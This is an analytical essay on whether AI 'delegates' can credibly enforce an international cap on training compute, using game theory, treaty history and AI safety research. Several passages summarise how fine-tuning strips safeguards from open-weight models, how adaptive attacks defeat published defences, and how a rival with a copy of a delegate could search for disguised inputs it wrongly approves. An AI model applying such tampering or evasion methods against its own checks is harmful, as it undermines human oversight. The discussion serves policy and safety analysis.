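A contract that everyone has seen can still fail if its parties can change it later. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why with a bargaining game. One player makes either a mean or a generous offer. The second player gets 1 by accepting the mean offer, 3 by accepting the generous one and nothing by refusing the mean one. She wants to commit to refusing mean offers, so she signs a contract with a third party that requires her to pay 1 more if she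 accepts any offer than if she refuses it.

If a mean offer arrives anyway, she and the third party can cancel the contract, accept the offer and share the extra 1. The first player foresees this and makes the mean offer. If the third party cannot see which offer arrived, however, it may suspect that she has received the generous offer and only wants to pay less, so it refuses to change the contract and the commitment holds. But Gerratana and Koçkesen also give an example of a game in which the contract has no effect even when the third party cannot see the first move. In their survey of earlier research, they describe a model in which the parties announce a contract publicly and may then change it in secret. In that model, whether the announcement still commits anyone depends on how the players' choices affect each other.

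In all these cases, the commitment survives because somebody other than the player has a reason to object to a change. A software delegate has no money at stake and no information that its government lacks, and the government can overwrite its file instead of renegotiating with it. Any resistance to a change therefore has to come from how the network is built, the hardware, another party or a penalty.

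### Can developers make a network resist retraining?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily defeat current safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models with published weights, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of further training. For each pairing of model and tampering method, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for full and convincing help. After the worst kind of tampering, every model scored above 0.74.

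Those safeguards concern harmful requests, not training permits. But a delegate's tendency to refuse disguised oversized training runs would also come from training, and nobody has shown that it would last longer than those safeguards did.

Some researchers try to make retraining slow instead of impossible. If a training step changes the weights too much, the model stops improving. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rescale parts of a network so that it gives the same answers as before but can only be trained in steps too small to have much effect. They also prove that someone who knows enough about the defence can make training fast again by adding to the model, which increases its size only linearly. The proof covers a broad class of similar defences, and they say that no known method definitively prevents retraining.

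A state is also a stronger opponent than these defences are meant to stop. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch. State A trained its delegate, and it may have kept a copy from before its engineers added the defence. Even if nobody could retrain the delegate's network, State A could still run a different one.

The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text after removing material related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could. That further training used 300 million tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used in the original training, so a government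 could easily afford more. The models could also use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it in the prompt.

This approach suits a promise about what AI systems can do, such as a guarantee that a country's models cannot design certain weapons. It is much harder to apply to the training cap, because a delegate has to know how companies might disguise large runs in order to catch them, but needs no knowledge to approve every application.

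New chips and training methods will bring new ways to disguise a training run, and the delegate will have to learn to recognise them, so State B could not insist that the delegate's weights never change. Hossain and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. An honest update could therefore break the commitment by accident, and State B might be unable to tell whether the break was deliberate.

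### Successors and other departments

A state may also be able to make its delegate irrelevant without changing it. AI systems already help to develop later ones, so a system that keeps its state's promise might help to build one that does not. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. In the compute-cap example, the delegate would probably authorise training its own replacement, because training a permit-checking network could take far less compute than the cap allows.

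Patell and Guest consider a rule under which a system would help to build another only if the new one kept the same guarantee, including this rule. They expect this to be extremely difficult, since developers cannot yet reliably steer even one generation of systems. If each handover had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the guarantee, the guarantee would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten handovers. State A could also avoid the rule by having human engineers, or an older system without the rule, build the successor.

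A broader delegate has a similar weakness. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi ask which of a state's agents a treaty should bind. If it binds only agents in certain roles, the government can give a forbidden task to another department's agents. The treaty could instead bind every agent the state deploys, or every agent operating from its territory. Either rule would give State B far more to verify and may also raise new legal questions.

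### How quickly must the rival notice?

If State B cannot prevent a swap, it may still deter one by reacting quickly. The earlier calculation for hidden violations also applies to a secret swap that State B notices after d periods, if cooperation then ends for good. To allow for other payoffs, suppose State A receives T in each period of undetected cheating, R from mutual cooperation and P from mutual defection. The fraction δ now applies to each period instead of each year.

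An honest State A gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it swaps the delegate, it gets T for d periods and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^d) + Pδ^d]/(1 − δ).

Honesty is therefore at least as good as swapping when

δ^d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right side is one half, as before. If δ is 0.95, State B can take up to 13 periods to notice. A larger reward for cheating leaves much less time:

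| Reward for undetected cheating (T) | Longest delay that still deters a swap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13 periods |
| 10 | 4 periods |
| 20 | 2 periods |
| 40 | 1 period |
| 100 | less than 1 period |

Once the reward exceeds 41, even one full period is too long for State B to wait before ending cooperation. If a period is a year and the reward builds up evenly, State B would have to end cooperation within about five months to deter a swap worth 100 a year.

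The calculation also assumes that State A's payoff falls back to 1 once State B reacts. But a forbidden training run might give State A a lasting lead. If State A still got 4 in every period after discovery, State B could not react fast enough to deter it, because State A would always get more by cheating than the 3 it gets by complying.

Frequent attestation could reveal a swap on the declared machine within seconds, but State B's government would still have to believe the evidence and act on it, which could take years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles prohibited. Russia denied it, and the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019.

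### Inspections, notice and shared keys

One remedy is to give a new version of the delegate no authority until the other state has inspected it. The other state would then see every declared change before it took effect. But an inspection can wrongly reject an honest version. If that happens 2 per cent of the time and both states update their delegates every month, inspections would reject at least one honest version in about 38 per cent of years. With one update a year on each side, the figure would be about 4 per cent. State B could also delay its approval of an urgent correction to win a concession on something else.

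A notice period would avoid that veto. State A would have to announce a change in advance and leave the old delegate in charge until the period ended. If State B could resume its own large runs by then, State A would gain nothing, because its payoff would be 3 during the notice period and 1 afterwards. The period must be at least as long as State B needs to respond. If State B had closed its largest data centres and needed a year to reopen them, six months' notice would give State A a six-month advantage.

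A notice requirement does not stop a state from secretly swapping its delegate, so the states might also share control of the permit machine. They could build it to load a new delegate only if both states had signed the file, or if State A had signed it and the notice period had expired. A partial precedent is the Thor nuclear missiles that the United States stationed in Britain from 1958 to 1963. Launching one required a British officer and an American officer, each with a separate key. But the two countries were allies, and neither had to worry much that the other would tamper with the locks.

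A rival would have to worry that the state might retrain, replace or overrule its delegate. Patell and Guest cite the coded locks on nuclear weapons as some evidence that states can lock a weapon credibly, but they note that these locks restrain individuals, not the military as a whole. A shared key for the delegate would have to restrain the government that owns the building it runs in, and that government could install another machine without the lock.

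The chip licences described earlier would make this harder if they could be issued only by a delegate that both states had signed. Patell and Guest discuss a related proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, but cite an estimate that the technology may need several more years of development.

### Penalties that a state cannot cancel

State A could agree in advance to a penalty for swapping its delegate, rather than try to prevent a swap. For example, it could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke the agreement. If the game were played only once and State B were certain to discover a breach, assets worth 2 would deter State A from cheating for a payoff of 5 instead of 3. If the payoff from cheating were 100, the assets would have to be worth 97.

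Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow:

- State A could wait until it had its assets back and then break the agreement.
- The power shift problem applies here too, since AI might make the country too rich to miss the assets.
- A state with overwhelming military power might take the assets back by force.

Their most practical suggestion is to use AI chips as the assets. State A could keep many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it complied. It would never need them back, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. State A would then have to attack its rival and the host at the same time to keep the benefit.

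The host must also be hard to buy off. In Schelling's example, a buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and the third party has good reason to accept because it wins nothing if the buyer keeps his word. Schelling suggests that betting with several people would make buying them off more expensive, and State A could likewise divide its chips among several hosts.

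The economists Baliga and Sjöström observe that renegotiation after a breach is less of a problem when the punishment is a fine paid to a third party. Cancelling the fine would cost the third party as much as it saved the offender. A host that may keep the chips after a breach therefore has little reason to forgive the breach, but it may be too quick to declare one.

Automatic degradation would remove the host. A mechanism would lock or destroy some of State A's own important assets when it received credible evidence of a breach. The breach Patell and Guest consider is a surprise military attack, and their toy example of a mechanism is a switch that cuts the power to military data centres. For the cap, the trigger could be evidence of an unapproved delegate.

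They compare this to the "snapback" of sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A participating government first had to decide to report serious non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

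Unlike imposing a fine, destroying a data centre leaves less for everyone. After a breach, both states might prefer to cancel the penalty and agree on something else, just as the parties in Gerratana and Koçkesen's example prefer to tear up their contract. The threat would deter less if they could cancel it, but if nobody could, a false alarm might do enormous damage, and a hostile state would have a reason to fake the evidence that triggers the mechanism. A temporary lock on some of State A's chips would limit the damage from an error but also deter less. State A could also build new systems outside the mechanism's reach.

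### A delegate that nobody can correct

If these remedies worked perfectly, State A could never change its delegate, even to fix a mistake. A limit of 10²⁷ operations might become pointless as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. A bug might lead the delegate to refuse lawful training runs. Both governments might come to regret the rule itself.

Patell and Guest raise a more general concern about passing guarantees from one AI system to the next. Many researchers think people must be able to change an AI system's goals to reduce the risk of serious accidents. A guarantee that survives every attempt to remove it would deliberately take away that ability. The same technique could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

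Treaties usually let states withdraw. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it does not need their permission. The 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defences required six months' notice. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June.

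States have also found ways to weaken the notice periods required for leaving treaties. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, it argued that only one day of notice remained. In 2019, the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and 16 days later tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. It had been able to prepare during the notice period.

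A delegate could follow a similar rule with fewer loopholes. Corrections signed by both states would take effect immediately. A change that only one state wanted would take effect after a year, and suspending the notice would restart the one-year wait. The delegate would keep enforcing the cap until then. State A could still prepare for a large run during that year, but State B would know about the notice and could also prepare.

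This commitment is temporary, like that of Schelling's board, but it would be enough for some purposes. The large run described earlier takes about four months, so a year's notice would cover the whole run and leave State B time to respond. Neither state would have to accept a permanent rule.

It would not reassure a state that fears a permanent shift in power. In the earlier example based on Powell's argument, the declining state could expect 48 a year from attacking now, compared with 50 from an even split and 36 once its rival could demand more. If the two states' delegates could enforce the even split for a fixed time, with δ at 0.95, that time would have to be 38 years for waiting to be at least as attractive as war. Few governments would give software that much authority for 38 years without being able to change it on their own.

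## Does showing the code to a rival expose a state to exploitation?

A rival has to know how a state's delegate makes decisions before it can rely on the delegate, but it could also use that knowledge to exploit the state. The rival could learn what terms the state would settle for, discover technical or military secrets, or search for inputs that make the delegate err.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one side can pay to find out what the other side's AI agent will do before choosing its own move. Who benefits depends on the game:

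| What the two sides face | Who can gain when one side reads the other's agent |
|---|---|
| Only distrust of the agent prevents a deal | Both, if reading is cheap |
| One side's gain is always the other's loss | Only the reader |
| Committing first is an advantage | Only the side being read |
| The deal depends on one side keeping a secret | Neither |

In their example of the third case, the reader's payoff can fall from 2 to 1 even if reading is free and voluntary, because the other side commits to the move that suits it best and the reader has to adapt. In the last case, two potential partners consider starting a business in which one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other could predict the password, it would steal the money, so the first would refuse to join. A training cap mostly resembles the first case, but a delegate with wider duties could face any of them.

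### What the state would settle for

In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, war is worth 40 to each state. Suppose State A tells its delegate to accept any share above 40. If State B reads this instruction, it can offer 41 and keep 59. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, in which a party that reveals its true position gets terms no better than walking away.

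State A could instead instruct its delegate to refuse anything below 50. If State B believes that nobody can change the instruction, its best reply is to offer 50, because war would give it only 40. The code shows what the delegate will accept, but not the least that State A's government would have accepted.

A delegate that only enforces an agreed cap has no such bargaining position to reveal, but its code may show how much cheating it would tolerate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an investor who can lend $100,000 to a man represented by a robot. Both sides gain $20,000 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, it takes her money. For $2,000 she can learn how often the robot cooperates, but not what it will do this time.

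Once the lender has paid $2,000 to inspect the robot, she will lend as long as it cooperates at least five times in six. Its owner therefore has no reason to make it more reliable than that. But at that rate she gains nothing on average from lending and cannot recover the $2,000, so she doesn't inspect the robot and no deal takes place.

The outcome improves if she can also lend on safer terms, with smaller gains and losses. The robot then has to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time to keep her from choosing the safer terms, and both sides can profit if inspection is cheap enough. A delegate for the cap could likewise respond to moderate doubts by allowing slightly larger runs, instead of tolerating everything up to a threshold its rival can read in the code.

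### Secrets that inspectors learn along the way

Arms control has long had a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

In the cap game, State B has to catch a cheating delegate with probability *q* of at least one half. Suppose its inspectors also learn about State A's military computing, and State B could use this knowledge to attack for a payoff of 1 + 3*q*. State B prefers the 3 it gets from the agreement if *q* is no more than two-thirds, so inspections that catch between 50 and 67 per cent of cheats would work.

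If the facilities hold more secrets and an attack would yield 1 + 5*q*, State B can be trusted with a detection rate of at most 40 per cent, which is too low to deter State A. Even in the milder case, no detection rate works if undetected cheating is worth 10, because deterring State A then requires a rate of 78 per cent, which is more than State B can be trusted with.

If transparency did not conflict with security, a deal would always be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, however tempting cheating was. Perfect monitoring would leave the inspecting state no worse off militarily than it would be without an agreement, and both states would save the cost of an arms race.

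They find the trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, too, most agreements limited weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

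The trade-off can be less decisive when a rival's politics are unsettled. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that when a change of leader or social unrest creates uncertainty, states that expect deception can be led to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what it computes, so verifying a training cap would require the other state's cooperation. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors discover less by accident. Even a list of chip locations could be dangerous, because a rival could use it to choose targets if the state's armed forces depend on those chips. The delegate may also contain secrets. A network trained on past permit applications may have memorised parts of them, and its ability to recognise disguised training runs could reveal how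 a country's companies train their models.

*Treaty-Following AI* presents its proposal as a way to ease this trade-off, because a rival may need fewer human inspections of what a government does with such agents. This is plausible for a permit office whose delegate does one job, but the instructions, memory and tools of a military or intelligence agent would contain some of the state's most sensitive secrets. The proposal would ease the trade-off only if the rival could check the agents without reading all the information they hold.

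### Searching for the delegate's mistakes

State A's delegate has to judge whether State B's delegate will keep the cap. If State B has a full copy of State A's delegate, it can privately test which programs the delegate would accept. Suppose a disguised cheating program has one chance in 1,000 of passing as honest. If State B tries 5,000 independent variants on its copy, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes, which it can then submit.

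Recent evidence suggests that defences built into language models often fail against an opponent that adapts to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a better result from a much smaller test. In 12 attempts, no attacker got the system to authorise an action, not even one with the most inside knowledge. The system's designers had also confirmed this protection by checking every case in a model of the system.

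Inspecting a delegate helps an attacker most where the delegate relies on learned judgement. A line of ordinary code that refuses any run declared above the limit works just as well after a rival has read it. If its proof checker is sound, so does DupocBot, which cooperates only after finding a proof that the other side will cooperate. But a neural network that judges whether several small runs belong together may have blind spots, and a rival with a copy of the network can find them more easily.

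Attackers could also come from within State A. If the copy leaked, a company there could test permit applications on it until one passed. State A's government could do the same without a leak, because it already has the delegate. Keeping the weights secret from State B therefore does not stop State A from searching for applications that its own delegate would wrongly approve.

### Who shows its code first?

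In a program game, each side submits its program without seeing the other's. Suppose instead that State A publishes a delegate it cannot change, and State B then designs its own.

If State A has chosen DupocBot, it risks little by showing its code, because State B still does best by submitting a delegate that provably keeps the cap. Moving first even has an advantage, because State B can see that State A will reciprocate. If both states submitted at once, each might choose to break the cap because it expected the other to do so.

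CupodBot, the more trusting rule, does not protect State A from exploitation. State B could read CupodBot's limit on proof length and write a delegate whose cheating takes a longer proof to establish.

Conditions can also fail to protect the first mover when the states disagree about terms. Suppose one version of the cap gives State A 4 and State B 2, another gives State A 2 and State B 4, and without an agreement each gets 1. If State A's delegate will enforce whichever version State B's delegate enforces, State B will build a delegate that enforces only the second version. State A would have done better to publish a delegate that enforces only the first, since State B would then get 2 by agreeing and 1 by refusing.

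Even DupocBot protects only State A's move, not the information in its code. If State B studies the code and then withdraws, State A's delegate can respond by authorising large runs, but State B keeps what it has learned. Exchanging hashes beforehand, as described earlier, stops State B from adapting its delegate to State A's, but State B can still read State A's file and then refuse to hand over its own.

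### Disclosing a secret only on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the theory to this problem by letting each side's device decide what to disclose as well as how to act. An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), works through an example about war, which the following numbers illustrate.

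State A offers State B a share of a territory worth 100. If State B refuses, they fight, and each loses 10 regardless of who wins. State B would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. State B knows which it is, while State A considers the two equally likely.

A strong State B expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, so it will accept an offer of 50, while a weak one will accept 20. If State A offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when State B is weak and gets 30 from war when State B is strong, for an average of 55. State A therefore offers 20, and a strong State B fights.

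In general, let p_S and p_W be State B's chances of winning when strong and weak, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war as fractions of the territory's value. State A makes the low offer if it thinks the probability that State B is strong is below

(p_S − p_W)/(p_S − p_W + c_A + c_B),

which is 0.6 here.

State B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. The weak point could be in either of two places, and State A would lose more by striking the wrong one than it would gain by striking the right one, so it will not guess. If State A knew the location, it would offer a strong State B 50 and then strike anyway, which would reduce State B's payoff by, say, 15, to 35. State B therefore prefers to keep its secret and fight for an expected 50.

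Conditional disclosure avoids this war. State B's device reveals State B's strength and weak point only if State A's device is committed to making a fair offer and not exploiting the weak point. Suppose the agreed offer is 55 to a strong State B and 25 to a weak one. Each type of State B then gets 5 more than it could expect otherwise. State A gets the remaining 45 or 75, an average of 60 instead of 55.

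The general theorem covers any number of players. Each player's private information is its "type", and each can disclose its exact type or nothing. The players all submit devices that follow the same plan:

- If every other device is the agreed one, disclose the type to all of them and play the agreed move for everyone's types.
- If one player has submitted a different device, disclose nothing to that player and punish it.

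DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every type of every player at least what that type could expect under punishment. The punishers may share their secrets with each other but must keep them from the player they are punishing, who might otherwise use them to escape the punishment.

Disclosure has to be verifiable, because a weak State B would otherwise claim to be strong and collect 55 instead of 25. Under an earlier theorem by Forges, players who cannot verify each other's claims are limited to agreements that give nobody a reason to lie about their type, which rules out this agreement.

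The theorem also assumes that the players submit their devices at the same time, that the devices bind them, and that all of them share a trustworthy source of random numbers. As the devices recognise only the agreed ones, they are as fragile as Howard's exact-copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that simulates the others, building on Oesterheld's. It occasionally cooperates without checking, with a probability governed by ε, so a cheat can gain a little. If *u* is the largest payoff any player can get, the gain is at most

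*u*[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1],

or about 2 per cent of *u* when ε is 0.01.

Conditional disclosure is unnecessary if State B can show its strength without exposing its weak point. A strong State B then has no reason to hide its strength, so State A can take a refusal to show it as a sign of weakness. Disclosing only the strength would also be simpler than making disclosure conditional.

Software adds its own difficulty. If State B's code contains facts about its army, State A learns them as soon as it reads the code, before any device has checked whether the conditions hold.

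### Ways to show less

The easiest remedy is to disclose the rule but not the data behind it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest modular programs, in which the part that chooses a move is separate from the part that stores private information. The compute-cap delegate already works partly this way, because the permit applications stay private.

A state can also reveal the odds of a random choice without revealing the result. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent gains nothing from learning that a robot plays each move a third of the time, but wins every round if it can predict the robot's next move. A delegate that selects data centres for surprise checks could publish its odds and keep each selection secret. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in some games where privacy matters, revealing only the odds leads to better outcomes overall than revealing the exact move. Revealing the decision rule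 without revealing secrets is much harder with a neural network, because its weights may mix the rule with what it learned from secret data.

State A could keep even the rule hidden and give State B a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has some property, such as refusing every run declared above the limit. State B would then have no copy to test attacks on, but it would learn only about properties it had thought to ask about and could define exactly. Such proofs therefore suit the hand-written part of the delegate better than the network.

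The network could instead go to a sealed facility. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a secure box in which copies of both sides' agents read each other in full and report only the agreed results. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Harack and colleagues describe a version for states in which both sides jointly build and guard a data centre on neutral territory. State A would supply encrypted files that match its published hashes, State B would supply secret tests, and only the test results would leave the building.

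No existing system fully achieves this. According to Harack and colleagues, experts in 2025 did not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. Detailed measurements of a chip's power use can also reveal the data it is processing. The tests would have to run without human inspectors, who could remember what they saw.

The permitted answers can also reveal secrets. Suppose State B is allowed to ask whether State A's negotiating delegate would accept a given share of the territory, and the delegate's minimum is a whole percentage from 1 to 100. State B can halve the remaining range with each question, so it needs at most seven to find the exact minimum. The states would have to agree in advance on which questions the facility may answer, and how many.

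A trusted third party could examine both delegates and announce only its verdict. This needs less new technology, but both governments have to believe that the inspectors will not pass on what they learn. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections by the United Nations weapons commission after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but the inspections never gave other governments enough assurance of this, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

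For a training cap, the two states could publish the hand-written rules and examine the networks only in a sealed facility. State B's inspectors would then probably catch less cheating than if they could experiment freely with the weights. A state that wants to keep its network secret may therefore have to accept a smaller role for it.

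## Could delegates that keep their commitments still leave states worse off?

Suppose both states can read each other's delegates, confirm which delegates are in charge and prevent secret changes to them. This would rule out broken promises, but some promises do harm even when everyone keeps them.

### Unequal terms and deadlock

Under the folk theorem, any feasible outcome that gives each state at least its threat point, which is 1 in the cap example, can be an equilibrium. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose State A's delegate keeps the cap and State B's breaks it half the time, but either delegate will always break it if the other's code departs from this plan. State A then gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, and State B gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. This is an equilibrium because either state would get at most 1 by submitting a different delegate.

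The terms can be even worse for State A. If State B's delegate breaks the cap with probability x, State A gets 3(1 − x), which is more than the 1 it would get without an agreement as long as x is below two-thirds. At two-thirds, State A gains nothing from the agreement and State B gets about 4.33.

State A might insist on equal terms instead. If its delegate accepts only equal terms, and State B's accepts only the split of 1.5 and 4, each delegate finds terms it doesn't accept in the other's code and breaks the cap. Both states then get 1, less than they would have got under either proposal. Each would have done better to accept the other's terms, but neither saw the other's delegate before submitting its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar danger, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other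 has done.

Talking beforehand may not help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that two parties may fail to agree on a deal because they disagree about what would happen without one. Take the territory worth 100, where war is worth 40 to each state, and let each state demand either 55 or 45. If both demand 55 they fight, and if both ask for 45 they split the territory evenly. A state that expects its rival to settle for 45 with probability p can expect

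55p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 15p

from demanding 55. If both states put p at 0.8, each expects 52, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. They can't both be right, but neither has a reason to sign. Each also has a reason to overstate its confidence, so asking them what they expect would not settle the matter.

### Avoiding the cost of a deadlock

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a partial answer. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as the old instructions would have, however the delegates would have played under them. The parties don't have to predict the outcome or agree on what is fair.

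In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert and whether to send an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both will arm, and the payoffs are then:

| | Country B claims the desert | Country B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country A claims the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Country A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

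The parliaments do not know what their commissions will choose, but they can instruct both not to arm and to decide about the claim as if two rival claims would give each country −3. This choice has the same structure as the original one, so the commissions should choose the same way. If both claim the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3, because neither has an army to fight over it. Every other result is as good as before.

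In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each country claims the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need this calculation, because the new instructions cannot hurt them whatever the probabilities are.

The pretence about the cost is essential because, if the commissions used the true payoffs for unarmed claims, claiming would always be better than holding back. Both would then claim and get 1, and a country that would otherwise have taken the desert unopposed, for a payoff of 2, would be worse off. Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since otherwise an unarmed country could face an armed rival. Inspectable delegates are well suited to this kind of condition.

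Two states could use the same idea if they wanted to limit training but disagreed about whose companies should get the larger allowance. Their delegates would bargain as if failure meant an unrestricted race. If bargaining failed, they would instead impose a temporary limit that both governments preferred to a race. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that do this by replacing a clash between their default moves with a better outcome. If the programs propose different improvements, they fall back on the defaults.

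None of this makes the terms fairer. A state that would have accepted a payoff of 1.5 while its rival got 4 may still end up with 1.5. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts this as a strength, because neither side has to refuse the change for fear of losing bargaining power.

States might still refuse the scheme because it could lead their rivals to demand more. If a failed negotiation would do less harm, a state may push harder, much as an insured driver may take less care. A government could reassure its rival by showing that its delegate makes the same demands it would have made if the rival had rejected the scheme. To verify this, the rival would have to establish how the delegate would have acted in a situation that never arose, which is hard to do for a neural network.

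The states may also prefer different improvements, which leaves them with a new version of their original dispute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size they studied. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements available much more often and increased the gains. But it also tended to make choosing among improvements harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

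They also propose bringing in an outside investor. In their version of Chicken, two drivers who both refuse to swerve lose 9 each, and any other outcome gives them 6 in total. The drivers could agree that if both refuse, they will avoid the crash, collect the 6 and pay the investor 24. Each still ends up with −9, so the reason to swerve is unchanged. The investor pays for this right in advance, and the drivers split that payment whatever happens. If each refuses to swerve one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. If the drivers were rival governments, the investor would have to believe that both would pay an enormous sum just after their negotiations had failed.

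### When the rule is wrong

States still have to turn agreed terms into code, and the code may not do what its authors meant. This happened with The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a shared ledger that can also run software. In 2016, a few months after the fund opened, attackers took about $50 million. The code was public and ran as written, but it paid out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance, so an attacker's program could request the same money repeatedly. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to rewrite the ledger and return the money.

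The compute-cap rule could contain a similar gap. Developers often improve a model by having it write many answers and training it on the best ones. Suppose a company in State A plans to use 8 × 10²⁶ operations to write the answers and 4 × 10²⁶ to adjust the weights. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ is above the limit of 10²⁷, but State A's delegate will authorise the run if it counts only the operations that adjust the weights.

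State B's inspectors may have taken "operations in this run" in that line to cover both kinds. If State B's delegate counts both, it will refuse the same project at home. It might also conclude that State A's delegate permits oversized runs, and lift the cap in response. The two governments could correct the definition together, as Ethereum's users did with the ledger, but the state that gains from the mistake has little reason to agree.

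Terra failed in 2022 even though its code worked as designed. Its digital coin, TerraUSD, was supposed to be worth one dollar. Anyone could exchange a TerraUSD coin for a dollar's worth of a second coin, Luna, so traders had a reason to buy TerraUSD whenever its price fell below a dollar. This worked only while people wanted to own Luna. When confidence collapsed, holders rushed to exchange their TerraUSD. The code created new Luna to pay them, which lowered Luna's price, so each further exchange required more Luna. About $45 billion of market value disappeared in less than a week. Proving that the code met its specification would not have prevented this, because the specification depended on a false premise about how people would behave.

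The cap would be in danger if the delegates assumed that every alarm means the rival is cheating. Suppose they also monitor power meters, and a faulty meter makes it look as if State B has started a secret run. State A's delegate responds by authorising large runs, and State B's delegate sees this and does the same. By the time engineers repair the meter, State B really is training large models, so State A's delegate has no reason to restore the cap. Both delegates have followed their rules. If they judged each other only by their code, they could return to the cap after the repair, but nobody could undo the training already done.

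Even a low error rate matters over the life of a treaty. If each of two delegates has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent. Requiring alarms in two consecutive months would reduce this to about 1 per cent if the errors were independent. But a broken meter will probably still be broken a month later, so the second reading should come from a different instrument. The delay would give a state that is cheating an extra month, which is less serious when a large run takes about four months, as in the earlier calculation.

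### Threats that nobody can call off

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it makes threats as believable as promises. A state that publishes its delegate first can insist on its preferred terms, as described earlier, and those terms can amount to extortion. If State A's delegate will break the cap unless State B lets it exceed the cap 60 per cent of the time, State B gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 if it gives in and 1 if it refuses. Without the delegate, State B could hold out for equal terms, since State A would rather have 3 than 1, but holding out achieves nothing if nobody can change the delegate.

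State B might try to prevent this by publishing a delegate that rejects all such demands. If both governments see an advantage in committing first, they may enter what some researchers call a commitment race and bind themselves before they have thought through the terms or learned what the other side is doing.

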